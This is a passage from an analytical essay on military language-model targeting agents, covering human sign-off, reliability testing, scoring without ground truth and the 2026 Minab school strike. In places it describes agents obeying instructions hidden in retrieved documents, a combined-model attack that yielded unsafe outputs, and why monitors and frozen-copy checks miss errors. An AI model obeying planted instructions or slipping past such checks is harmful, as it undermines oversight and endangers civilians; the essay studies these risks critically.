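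In the worked example, a general might refuse an agent that is wrong 5 percent of the time but accept it if an officer must approve every strike. If that officer has only seconds for each target, as in early, disputed reports about Israel's Lavender system, 49 of the 50 wrongful strikes may go ahead. The requirement would then have caused harm, because without it the general would have rejected the agent. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) calls a person who only approves a machine's actions "a design failure", because attention wanes and skills decay in a job that mostly involves doing nothing.

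Defenders of human involvement can reply that all this is a reason to design the human role well rather than abolish it. The careful reviewer prevents 15 wrongful strikes, while the hurried reviewer prevents one. Cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did. The programmers resolved 28 percent of hidden defects in their first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions turned out. A force could give its reviewers similar feedback by slipping known false targets into exercises and recording how many each person stops.

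A large military could also provide enough staff for good review. At Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take about 100 officers working eight-hour shifts. The delay is a more serious obstacle than staffing when a launcher is about to fire.

The reply is sound, but its supporters must then measure whether the human role works. Green similarly proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting the algorithm.

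### Approval without judgment

Davidovic doubts that any design can make a human's final approval an effective check once language-model agents merge the intelligence and manage the battle. Such an agent makes judgments that staff used to make. It shapes the options a commander sees, decides when to consult a human, and interprets the rules that tell it when to ask. It also reorders its smaller goals as events unfold, and its memory of earlier missions changes how it interprets the next one.

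Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgment must form a meaningful part of the explanation of why an attack happened. A person can sign off on an attack without meeting this standard. For example, a police officer might tell a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but withhold a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. If the prosecutor files the charge, what the officer withheld explains the mistake. A commander who chooses among an agent's options is in the same position as the prosecutor.

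Davidovic argues that a person could not monitor the agent as it works, because it processes too much for anyone to follow. Another AI system would have to do the monitoring, and that system would have to make interpretations of its own. In Davidovic's view, having people design and test the agent is not enough either, because it later changes its goals so much that their intentions no longer explain what it did. Under these conditions, Davidovic concludes, requiring final human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" and distracts governments from safeguards that might work.

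This argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such agents. Commanders have always depended on what others choose to pass on. In Uruzgan, human analysts knew that children were present, but that information never reached the ground force. With an agent, there may be no human judgment anywhere in the chain. That matters a great deal to people who value such judgment for its own sake, but it does not by itself make errors harder to catch.

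A reviewer's ability to catch errors depends mainly on access to evidence through a route the agent doesn't control. The prosecutor would have learned of the video by calling the defense lawyer. An officer could watch the drone feed directly, or a separate team could review the original reports for a random sample of targets. Sampling would show the force how often its agent leaves out something vital, but it would not protect people at the sites nobody sampled.

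Davidovic recommends no longer treating human judgment as the central safeguard where it can't be effective, testing agents together with the people who use them, and building in controls that no language model interprets. One such control might be ordinary software that blocks any strike on a listed hospital. With these measures, engineers and testers would do most of the work of protecting civilians before any officer sees a recommendation.

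## Proving that a language-model agent is reliable enough

Engineers and testers need to know how often an agent goes wrong if they are to protect civilians before an officer sees any recommendation. Other industries have precise targets; aircraft makers, for example, must show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Testers can measure an agent's error rate if the limit is a few errors per hundred decisions, but no practical amount of testing can establish a rate of one in a billion. Even a well-measured rate may not hold once the enemy, the data or the model changes.

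### Where numerical limits come from

Safety engineers ask how bad a failure would be and how often it is likely to occur. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, combines the two answers in a matrix. A catastrophic failure could kill someone, while a critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in the hospital. Marginal and negligible failures cause lesser injuries. The likelihood rating "improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million.

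| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High risk | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers must also assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons in this way, according to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, AcqNotes' guide to the standard. At the pace of US strikes in the war with Iran, about 340 a day, the agent in the reference case would make about seven wrongful strikes daily. That rate is frequent, and the risk is high because each strike could kill. The standard allows a high risk only if an official with the right authority formally accepts it before the system exposes anyone to it.

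For software, the standard relies much less on probability. Whitford's tutorial quotes its statement that software risk "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". Engineers instead combine severity with the software's degree of control, which Whitford lists in five steps from "autonomous" to "no safety impact". An agent that only advises would probably rank lower on this scale than one that fires a weapon, although its mistakes could kill the same people.

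IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on failures per use, and for one that runs continuously, it depends on failures per hour. Each level is ten times as strict as the one below. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculated how many uses without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that a function stays within a level's upper limit on failures.

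| Level | Failures per use | Failures per hour | Failure-free uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 30,000 |

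The reference agent, with 2 errors in 100 attacks, and the best human team, with 4 in 100, would both be in the weakest band. The comparison is loose because the levels describe protective functions such as shutdown systems. Ladkin also notes that IEC 61508 sets no explicit figures of this kind for software, whose failures it treats as systematic rather than random.

Aviation derived its target from accident records. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that in the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If aircraft systems accounted for 10 percent of them, they caused four accidents per 10 million hours, and the industry aimed for less than one in the same number of hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last step was to assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could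 cause a fatal accident and divide the target among them, which limits each to one per billion hours.

### Why the aviation figure is credible

Nobody flies an aircraft for a billion hours to test it, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the figures. Suppose an aircraft has three pumps but needs only one, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. All three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a billion.

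That multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If all three pumps draw on one fuse, a single fault can stop them together. *AC 25.1309-1A*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, therefore calls for isolation between systems as well as backups. Engineers also have decades of data on how parts wear out, and they know the range of temperatures and loads that an aircraft will meet. A certified design changes slowly, so old evidence still describes the aircraft in service.

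Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and every copy has the same ones, so identical backups don't protect against them. Separately written versions help less than expected. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, describes an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 7 of every 10,000 inputs, but versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

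### How many clean trials a limit requires

Testers have no component data to multiply, so they have to run the whole system and count errors. Suppose an agent makes an error in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The probability that it completes one trial without an error is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it completes *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

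After *n* clean trials, testers want the largest plausible value of *p*. By convention, they rule out any value that would produce such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time, so the largest remaining value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

By this rule, 300 error-free trials support a limit of 1 error in 100. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 error-free trials, or about 47,000 trials if one error occurs. A limit of 1 in a billion requires about three billion error-free trials, which would take 95 years at one per second.

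The reference case is much easier to test. If the agent's true rate is 2 in 100 and the best human team's is 4 in 100, running each through about 1,100 realistic simulated attacks would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is expensive but feasible. The number of trials is therefore a serious objection only to an outcome standard that demands figures like aviation's, not to one that bases its limit on human performance.

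Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Extrapolating from progress in fixing bugs doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

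However, the paper allows an exception that could help with agents. Its main example receives ten inputs per second, which gives it 36,000 chances to fail every hour. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each trial in a tenth of a second, it would need only about 16 months of testing to reach the same target. A targeting agent that makes a few hundred identifications a day is closer to this slow system. But testers must also know the correct answer in each trial. Finding it can take longer than running the software, and some planning tasks have no agreed correct answer.

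Other specialists have reached similar conclusions. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds that the levels of reliability testers can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) is more hopeful. It shows that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though Ashmore doubts that this is practical in every such case.

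Even a modest reliability figure depends on strict conditions. Ladkin explains that test inputs must have the same distribution as inputs in future use, that earlier runs must not affect later ones, and that testers must detect every failure. In his example of a hidden dependency, a developer had tried to avoid any reliance on GPS and assured assessors that the program had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Trials without a jammer would not have revealed the problem, however many were run.

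### Errors over many steps

To assess a suspected rocket launcher, an agent might take 50 steps, such as choosing sensors, reading reports and comparing images. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it gets all 50 right with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. To complete 99 percent of such tasks without error, it could get only about 1 step in 5,000 wrong.

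This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent repairs its mistakes. An agent that repairs nine out of ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent per step and completes about 95 percent of the tasks. The calculation is also too pessimistic if mistakes cluster. An agent that handles 98 tasks in 100 perfectly and gets half the steps wrong in the other two is right on 99 percent of steps and completes 98 percent of the tasks.

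Agents recover from some problems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults such as tool timeouts and error responses with a probability of 20 percent, and most models coped well. But a timeout is easy to notice. If an agent mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher, no error message appears, and later steps can build on the mistake. Richard and colleagues point out that in a team of agents, an error can seem more credible each time another agent relays it. The pessimistic calculation therefore applies better to unnoticed misidentifications than to broken tools.

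### The same task, five times

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an average success rate conceals much of what a user needs to know. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
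- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results when it does.

The agents attempted 165 research tasks that involved web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks such as changing airline bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers scored the consistency of results on each task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

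Consistency was low across all the models, so an agent that could do a task often failed when it tried again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of new releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all in research. Many models also did worse when researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A targeting agent might produce different lists when told to "find launchers near the road" and to "identify any rocket trucks along the highway".

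Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. On the research tasks, however, their confidence was no better than older models' at separating right answers from wrong ones. An officer who checked only the agent's least confident identifications could therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

None of these tasks was military, and models released since mid-2026 may do better. The measures separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent that always mistook drilling rigs for launchers would count as perfectly consistent. Consistency is still useful, because a commander could keep that agent away from drilling sites but couldn't plan around unpredictable mistakes. The customer-service test also shows how hard it is to establish ground truth. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks,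 so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

### When the test no longer matches the war

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rely on eight assumptions, including that testers can specify a system's inputs, that repeated trials are independent, and that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. They conclude that agents weaken all eight. They base this on the properties of agents and on public descriptions of test methods, not on trials in military operations. Classified programs may have filled some of the gaps in those methods.

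Testers normally divide a system's inputs into classes and try examples from each. This is difficult with an agent because its inputs are not fully defined in advance. It chooses many of them itself by deciding which sensors to query and which reports to read. Similar actions can also have very different consequences. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could classify both proposals as "reassign a unit" and test only the first.

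The agent may also change after the test. A new version of its language model may make different mistakes. Even without an update, an agent with a memory accumulates material it didn't have during testing. An agent that keeps a warship's operational picture from one watch to the next passes on its own earlier inferences along with observations, and the relieving officer can't tell the two apart. These additions to memory don't change the software version, so nothing in current practice prompts a new test.

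Teams of agents add uncertainty because one agent's output becomes another's input. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with less than 3 percent of an attacker's harmful requests. When the attacker used them together, 43 percent of attempts produced unsafe outputs.

An enemy makes reliability harder to prove by looking for inputs that cause errors. The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases, but an enemy who learns that a certain tarpaulin makes a launcher look like a farm truck will use that tarpaulin more often. An enemy might also make civilian trucks look like launchers so that the attacker kills civilians. Agents may also obey instructions hidden in documents they retrieve as evidence. A test can include known tricks, but it can't measure how often an enemy will invent new ones.

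### Copies that fail together

Armed forces may run thousands of agents on one model. Scharre's main concern in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) is that many copies of an autonomous weapon could fail at the same time and in the same way, attacking friendly forces or civilians before anyone could stop them. Officers make mistakes too, but they don't all have the same faults.

Suppose a force's agents make 1,000 identifications a day and 1 percent are wrong in the long run. If the errors are independent, there are about 10 each day, and a day with more than 25 is extremely rare. Now suppose instead that the agents are right on 99 days in 100, but on the other day unusual weather or a new decoy causes every copy to get every identification wrong. The long-run error rate is still 1 percent, but all 1,000 errors in those 100 days occur on the same day.

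This pattern can also make a test badly misleading. A 30-day trial has a 74 percent chance of including no bad day. Testers would then have 30,000 identifications without an error and might conclude, by the 3/*n* rule, that the agents make fewer than 1 error in 10,000. The true rate is a hundred times higher. The trial contained only 30 independent days, so the rule supports an upper limit of only 1 in 10.

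Scharre sees a human who must approve each attack as a natural fail-safe. The evidence on hurried reviewers gives reason to doubt that a person would catch a single error, but a person could more easily notice that something is badly wrong after the tenth strike on a farm. A human who can halt the whole fleet may therefore be useful even if individual reviews achieve little, provided that reports from the ground arrive quickly. Software that stops the agents when the number of targets suddenly jumps could do part of this job. Richard and colleagues also suggest buying from several suppliers, although the experiment with 27 programs is a reason not to assume that different models will fail independently.

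### Narrower claims and evidence that expires

Supporters of an outcome standard can respond by claiming only that an agent is reliable under specified conditions. Makers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is suited to, then test it within those limits. A military force could similarly approve an agent for one task in one area. This works best where the surroundings are simple, as they are under water. Battlefields on land are harder to describe in advance, and an enemy has an incentive to push the agent outside its approved conditions.

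Richard and colleagues recommend an assurance case, or safety case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. For a launcher-spotting agent, the claim might be that it will mark fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as launchers in one desert district, during daylight, over the next 30 days. The evidence might be a test in which it marked none of 300 civilian vehicles filmed there as launchers. The argument would have to explain why those vehicles resemble the ones on the road now, why the agent's memory won't alter its behavior, and why the enemy is unlikely to have a new decoy.

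They consider this connecting argument the weak point. A program can complete every required test without providing a good reason to expect the same performance in the field. A safety case doesn't remove that problem, but it requires someone to state the assumption about decoys, so an intelligence officer can say when it is no longer true.

The force can then keep checking the agent while it is in use. In a method Richard and colleagues describe, engineers keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly give it a sample of live inputs. If the copy's answers differ from the fielded agent's, accumulated memory may have changed the fielded agent's behavior. Approval can also expire after a set time or a marked change in behavior, with a named official responsible for renewing it.

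Monitoring is much better at finding changes than errors. If the agent and its frozen copy both mistake a well-drilling truck for a launcher, comparing them will not reveal the mistake. A force would have to investigate strikes on the ground to find such errors, and the US military's record of counting civilian deaths suggests it would miss many of them. Many of the proposed methods are also new, and nobody has validated them for military command.

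### The weapon and its users

People who make targeting decisions don't have to meet such numerical limits either. No army requires an officer to complete 30,000 trials without a failure before taking command. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and isn't swayed by fear or anger. No such soldier exists, and Heller expects machines to eventually comply with the law of war better than people do.

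This is a good answer to anyone who demands aviation's reliability figures from an agent but none from a human team. It is less helpful for showing that a particular agent is now more reliable than people. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* calls it "challenging, if not impossible" to determine whether a machine meets the standard expected of humans in the same situation, because conflicts are so varied and uncertain. Armies also have long experience of how tired or frightened soldiers fail, but much less of how language models fail.

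In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of war, objects to asking how reliable a weapon is in itself. Wood argues that even a rifle has no single rate of jamming. It jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and more often for a novice than for a marine who keeps sand out of it. The useful question is whether a system is reliable for a given task when a given user operates it. Wood would therefore compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones, rather than machines with people.

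Wood's other example is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area. It generally can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter, so it may hit the wrong one where both are present. Wood regards this as predictable behavior and blames the people who fired the missile in an unsuitable place. He adds in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that critics who call autonomous weapons too unreliable to be lawful misunderstand the duty of distinction.

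The contrast between the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis supports the point about users, since training and procedures affected how far crews trusted each system. But Wood's approach makes testing harder. A force with five kinds of unit and four kinds of terrain has 20 combinations to test. To support a limit of 1 error in 100 for each, testers would need 6,000 error-free trials instead of 300, and they might have to repeat them for a new model. His examples also assume that users know how a weapon fails. Soldiers can learn that sand jams a rifle, but an officer has no comparable rule for when a newly updated agent will misread a report.

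Although Wood emphasizes users, he does not require a person to supervise each attack. He suggests that a force could responsibly send an autonomous system to clear an enemy trench within a narrow area and period, much as artillery might shell it without a new decision for every round. The people who chose the trench and the limits would exercise most of the human judgment before the system started. A reliability test of the system would therefore have to include how well its users choose trenches.

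## What counts as an error in planning and intelligence work

To measure an error rate, testers need ground truth, an independently established correct answer to score each output against. For the question "Is this a tank?", they can park 50 tanks and 50 trucks in a field, record which is which, show a system the pictures and count its mistakes. They can test human analysts on the same pictures. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do much better, but it is clear what these figures measure.

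Other outputs are much harder to score. During the war with Iran, Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including directions of attack and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. There is no answer key that identifies the best plan. Intelligence reports raise similar problems. In one of Davidovic's examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a "small convoy", and an intercepted message asks for fuel for a different number of trucks. An agent might infer that the mismatch is itself significant. The enemy may be hiding trucks, or the patrol may have miscounted.

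### Four obstacles to scoring

Sometimes nobody ever learns whether an agent's conclusion was correct. Suppose an agent concludes that an enemy brigade intends to attack on Thursday, and no attack comes. The enemy commander may never have planned one, or may have planned one and called it off because of rain. Without captured documents or a prisoner's account, nobody will find out which. Physical facts can also remain unknown. After a strike deep in enemy territory, the attackers may never learn who was in the building.

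In other cases, a force learns the truth only about the options it chose. Suppose an agent marks 100 buildings as command posts and a commander strikes the 60 that look most convincing. Investigators find that 6 of the 60 were something else, an error rate of 10 percent. The evidence was weaker for the other 40, and if the agent was wrong about half of them, its error rate across all 100 was 26 percent. The force could correct this by sending drones to inspect a random sample of all the buildings, including those the agent never marked. It can't check plans this way, because a force that attacks from the north and loses ten vehicles can't go back and attack from the south to compare.

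An output can also change the outcome it predicts. If an agent warns of an attack on a bridge, the commander may send a battalion there, and the enemy may see it and stay away. Someone who compares the forecast with events would record a false alarm, although the warning may have saved the bridge. The effect can also make a wrong judgment look correct. If an agent labels a village hostile and soldiers search it roughly every night, the villagers may well start shooting at them.

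The last obstacle is that some questions are partly about values. If one plan would capture a hill in a day with 5 soldiers and 12 civilians killed, and another would capture it in three days with 9 soldiers and 3 civilians killed, people who knew these figures in advance could still disagree about which plan was better. They might weigh delay, soldiers' lives and civilians' lives differently. More evidence would help with the other obstacles, but it can't resolve this disagreement. The law's proportionality rule raises the same difficulty because it compares civilian harm with military advantage without providing a common unit.

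### Scoring an agent against experts

When a task has no established correct answer, testers can ask experts and count how often the agent agrees with them. This is reasonable if the experts agree with one another. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts agree on proportionality.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a study of 289 academic experts in law and the ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. The researchers presented two wartime scenarios and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. They examined whether the experts' answers converged, responded to relevant factors, and were robust to bias.

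Unlike the lay people, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group agreed reasonably well on how to apply it. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts could supply a number that, multiplied by a target's military value, would give the number of civilian deaths permitted, "but they couldn't".

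Disagreement among experts is a serious problem for scoring a machine against them. Suppose five experts would accept at most 0, 2, 5, 10 and 30 civilian deaths in an attack on the same target, and an agent would accept at most 6. The agent is near the middle of the panel, yet three of the experts would consider its limit unlawful. Replacing two experts could change the agent's score a great deal. The agent in the reference case halves the error rate, but for proportionality judgments this has no definite meaning until someone decides which experts are right.

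The study's other two criteria are more useful because they don't require an agreed number. Testers can check whether an agent accepts fewer deaths when the target matters less, and whether its answer stays the same when they change an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the facts. An agent that fails these tests is defective whichever expert is right. However, an agent that consistently accepted far too many deaths would pass.

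*In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article about the study, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to offer practical guidance. It suggests using virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would focus on the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards. Neither proposal involves scoring the number itself, and Cohen's fits well with a law that mostly requires careful conduct.

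### Simulated wars

In a simulator, testers can run two plans a thousand times each against the same enemy, which they can't do in a real war. This deals with the problem of judging options that nobody chose, but it only shows which plan works best against the simulated enemy. If the programmers assumed that trucks always withdraw by road, plans that block the roads will do well, and an agent that practices in the simulator will learn to block roads, even though a real enemy might drive across the fields. The programmers must also decide how many points to deduct for a civilian death, so they have to answer the question about values before they can use the simulator to rank plans.

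One good plan is also weak evidence about the agent that produced it. Richard and colleagues describe two staffs who give the same planning system the same problem and receive different options, although neither has made a mistake.

### Eighty percent likely

Intelligence analysts often state their judgments as probabilities, which testers can check by grouping judgments with similar probabilities. An agent is well calibrated if the things it calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. Suppose it gives 100 judgments at 80 percent and 65 prove true. If the judgments were independent and each really had an 80 percent chance of being true, 65 or fewer would prove true only about once in 3,000 tries. The agent is almost certainly overconfident in cases like these, and a commander who knew nothing else should treat its "80 percent" as roughly 65 percent.

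That result does not show that any particular judgment was bad. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would see about 20 of its 100 judgments prove false. A judgment that proved true might also have been a lucky guess based on poor evidence. Nor does the overall figure give the right probability for the next judgment, because it can combine very different kinds of question:

| Subject of the judgment | Given as 80% likely | Proved true | Share |
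|---|---|---|---|
| What a vehicle is | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| What the enemy will do | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Both together | 100 | 65 | 65% |

In this example, a commander who treated every "80 percent" from the agent as 65 percent would trust it too little about vehicles and far too much about the enemy's plans.

A well-calibrated agent can also be useless. If one vehicle in ten on a road is military, an agent that gives every vehicle a 10 percent chance of being military is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which ones are. Testers can also measure calibration only on judgments they can later check. If they can check 100 judgments out of 400, and those are mostly the easy ones, the agent will look better than it is. Calibration can't be used for pure questions of value, because no later event can show whether 12 deaths were excessive.

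### Checking the agent's sources

Testers can instead examine how an agent reached its answer. Richard and colleagues warn that scoring only final results hides failures along the way, such as unsafe actions and invented tool calls. Even when the agent's conclusion has no definite right answer, a tester can establish whether the agent opened the report it cites, whether the report supports the claim, and how old the satellite image is.

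An agent can cite genuine sources accurately and still be wrong because the sources are wrong. Its written explanation may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that reorders a force's priorities during a battle. The new orders look the same whether the agent responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. The agent that maintains the warships' shared picture chooses its own sources, so the picture's completeness depends partly on the system being tested, and sources the agent never queried can't contradict the picture.

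### When every dead person counts as a fighter

A review can draw on facts that nobody had at the time, but reviewers who know a plan failed may be too quick to call it foolish. Plans with a 70 percent chance of success should fail three times in ten. Reviews also depend on honest records, and casualty records are particularly easy to bias.

Suppose a force kills 100 people, 70 of them fighters and 30 civilians. Its staff record everyone killed as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, and relatives prove that 5 were civilians. The recorded error rate is 5 percent, but the real rate is 30 percent. This rule reverses the law's presumption that a person is a civilian.

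The errors in the record do more harm if engineers use it to test new agents. Suppose they give two agents the files on these 100 people. One agent marks all 95 recorded fighters and gets a perfect score, although 25 of them were civilians. The other correctly marks only the 70 real fighters, so the engineers would conclude that it missed 26 percent of the enemy and choose the worse agent. An agent trained on the record could also learn that farmers who drive at night are fighters, as could new human analysts who studied the same files.

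A more accurate record would have a third category for people whose status is unknown. If investigators could confirm only 40 fighters and 5 civilians among 100 people, the error rate would be between 5 and 60 percent. That range is too wide for most purposes, but it describes what the force knows.

Better records require investigators who are independent of the unit and the agent involved. Marguiles cites press investigations that documented flaws in how the US military examined reports of civilian casualties. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, includes post-strike assessments among the tasks that militaries can automate, but an agent that assessed its own strikes would not be independent.

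### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of young children. KEYT, a California television station, reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. AP (2026) reported in July that at least one US missile had struck the school.

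News organizations have documented the outdated target data most fully. The site was once part of a neighboring base that belonged to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. In March, people briefed on the military's investigation told the newspaper it was still unclear why the military had used outdated information and who had failed to verify it.

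The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a later Los Angeles Times report on the investigation. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

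AI's role is much less clear. Defense One (2026) explained in March that Anthropic's Claude was one component of the larger Maven system at US Central Command, which ran the campaign. Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role in the school strike, citing the investigation.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and built the target lists. These sources thought the compound had probably come from a list the US had compiled over decades. This was an early account, mostly from unnamed sources. Even if people originally listed the building, software could have ranked it or moved it forward on the morning of the strike.

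Official findings have been slow to appear. Lawmakers said that the general leading the inquiry had submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command had held it since, according to Egypt Independent. An official quoted by KEYT said the report was delayed because the failures needed further examination, as they went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that publication would wait until after the November midterm elections.

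In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes during the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Its experts cited the attack on the school, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

Minab shows how a score can be high when the result is terrible. The target database labeled the building a naval facility, but nobody had kept that label up to date, and testers could easily have mistaken it for ground truth. If they had scored agents against the database, they would have marked "naval facility" as correct and penalized an agent that used a current map to identify the building as a school.

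The errors are also hard to count. The analyst's warning went into a system that commanders didn't see, reviewers left the old entry in place, and someone approved the strike. A measure of wrong approvals would record a single error on February 28 and miss the database's other outdated entries, which could cause another wrong approval. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

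Better automation might have helped here. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Testers could score that check with just a set of sites whose current use they had established independently and a count of how many schools the software flagged.

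### Whether missing ground truth favors human judgment

Supporters of human involvement could argue that people should do the planning if nobody can score an agent's plans. They are right that a force can't show an agent stays within an error limit if it can't count the errors. Under an outcome standard, honestly applied, an agent could therefore not choose plans on its own until testers found a substitute measure they could trust.

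But human staff would fail the same standard. Generals don't learn how their rejected plans would have turned out either. The experts in the proportionality study understood the rule and still disagreed about how to apply it. The researchers concluded that their findings cast doubt on how reliably the rule protects civilians, even when armies try to follow it. At Minab, people had maintained the database and reviewed the building. Missing ground truth therefore undermines confidence in the accuracy of people and agents about equally.

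People have a stronger claim to decide questions of value. Someone has to decide how many civilian deaths to accept for the capture of a hill, and no test result can show that an agent is better qualified to do so. An agent's plans will still reflect some weighting of lives against delay, whether its designers chose that weighting or it emerged unnoticed from training. A government can at least require commanders to set the weighting openly.

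Even so, this is an argument for people to set the weighting, which they could do before a campaign without approving every plan. It also doesn't justify leaving factual checks to people if software does them better. Before the strike on Minab, the most useful question was whether the building was still a naval facility, and someone could have answered it with a recent photograph.

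## Deploying a system with a known rate of wrongful harm

Commanders who know an agent's error rate know in advance that some of its strikes will be wrongful. In the reference case, 2 of every 100 attacks are wrongful, so a commander who plans 1,000 attacks should expect about 20 wrongful strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of none is less than two in a billion. Many people forgive an accident more easily than a death that someone allowed for in a plan. But a commander who has no error figures will cause such deaths too, so it isn't obvious that knowing the error rate makes it wrong to use the agent, let alone criminal.

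### Intention, foresight and risk

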